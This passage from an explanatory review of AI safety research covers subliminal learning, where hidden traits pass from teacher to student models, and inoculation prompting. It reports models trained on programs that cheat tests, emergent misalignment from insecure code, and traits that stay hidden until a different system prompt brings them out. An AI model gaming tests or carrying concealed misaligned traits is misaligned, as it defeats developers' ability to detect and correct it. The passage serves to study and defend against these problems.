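which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the examples are about. If it started from different weights, it would have a different J, and the product could be negative.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning can be fragile. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of that addition limits how complex the change can be. Their teacher model had a preference for wolves, and the student, a version of Qwen, trained on 10,000 lists of numbers. Before training, the student named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time.

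| Student's answers naming wolves | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same system prompt in training and testing | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Empty system prompt in testing | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |

A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before a conversation. This one only identified the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. With an empty prompt, most of the effect disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

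In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, so it isn't only an artefact of LoRA. They also found it between models with different starting weights. In the next table, a student counts as a success if it favoured the animal more than every comparison student did, and the increase is the median among successes.

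| Teacher and student | Share of runs that succeeded | Increase in the chance of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model therefore isn't necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger when the student learns from lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, which carry more information. With this training, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Most of their detailed experiments used very small models, and the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the student's general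 language ability suffered.

Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. When the researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in one family of models, but 5 to 36 per cent in another.

Training a student on rewards instead of examples doesn't necessarily keep hidden traits from reaching it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trains only on its own outputs, but the model that scores them can still pass on a hidden trait through how it ranks them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that when each student taught the next, a trait that had reached the first student faded only slowly.

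It is less clear whether these students acquire a goal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies of preferences used teachers that liked the animal being tested. A student that talks about owls may therefore have acquired the teacher's liking for them or just the concept of an owl. Using a teacher that disliked owls would help separate these possibilities. Even if the student's answers showed a real liking for owls, that would be weak evidence that it would act to obtain them.

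### Learning a skill without an unwanted trait

If demonstrations can pass on unwanted traits, a developer needs a way to keep only what is useful in them. Two groups independently proposed inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds to the training examples an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals.

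They attribute this to how surprising the answers are. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. Under the usual training method, the push towards that answer is proportional to 1 minus its probability, so the instruction reduces the push from 0.999 to 0.1. Because the instruction already makes the Spanish answer likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In a further test, an instruction that referred to an invented fact worked only after the model had learned that fact, which supports this explanation.

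Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other ways. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, a technique called inoculation, greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, though the models still wrote insecure code. The researchers also found early evidence that inoculation reduces subliminal learning.

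Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model can learn a skill from flawed demonstrations. They trained a small model entirely on programs that cheated by passing only the test provided. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write valid code without learning to cheat. The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

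The instructions that worked best were usually those that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. But small changes in wording could matter. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced flattery, while telling it to "respond" that way was much less effective. Wichers and colleagues also note that developers have to know about the unwanted trait in advance, and that two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

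Inoculation may also hide a trait instead of preventing the model from learning it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against the effects of insecure code still misbehaved under various system prompts, including a harmless one. Tan and colleagues had seen something similar with the prompt "You write insecure code". A model that passes an ordinary test may therefore still show the trait in another context.

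*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a more selective version, which adds the instruction only to examples that a filter flags as showing the unwanted trait. When the filter missed some of these examples, more of the trait appeared in ordinary use, and at the highest error rate tested this happened in all six experiments. Adding the instruction to clean examples by mistake made comparatively little difference, so when a developer is unsure about an example, inoculating it is usually the better choice.
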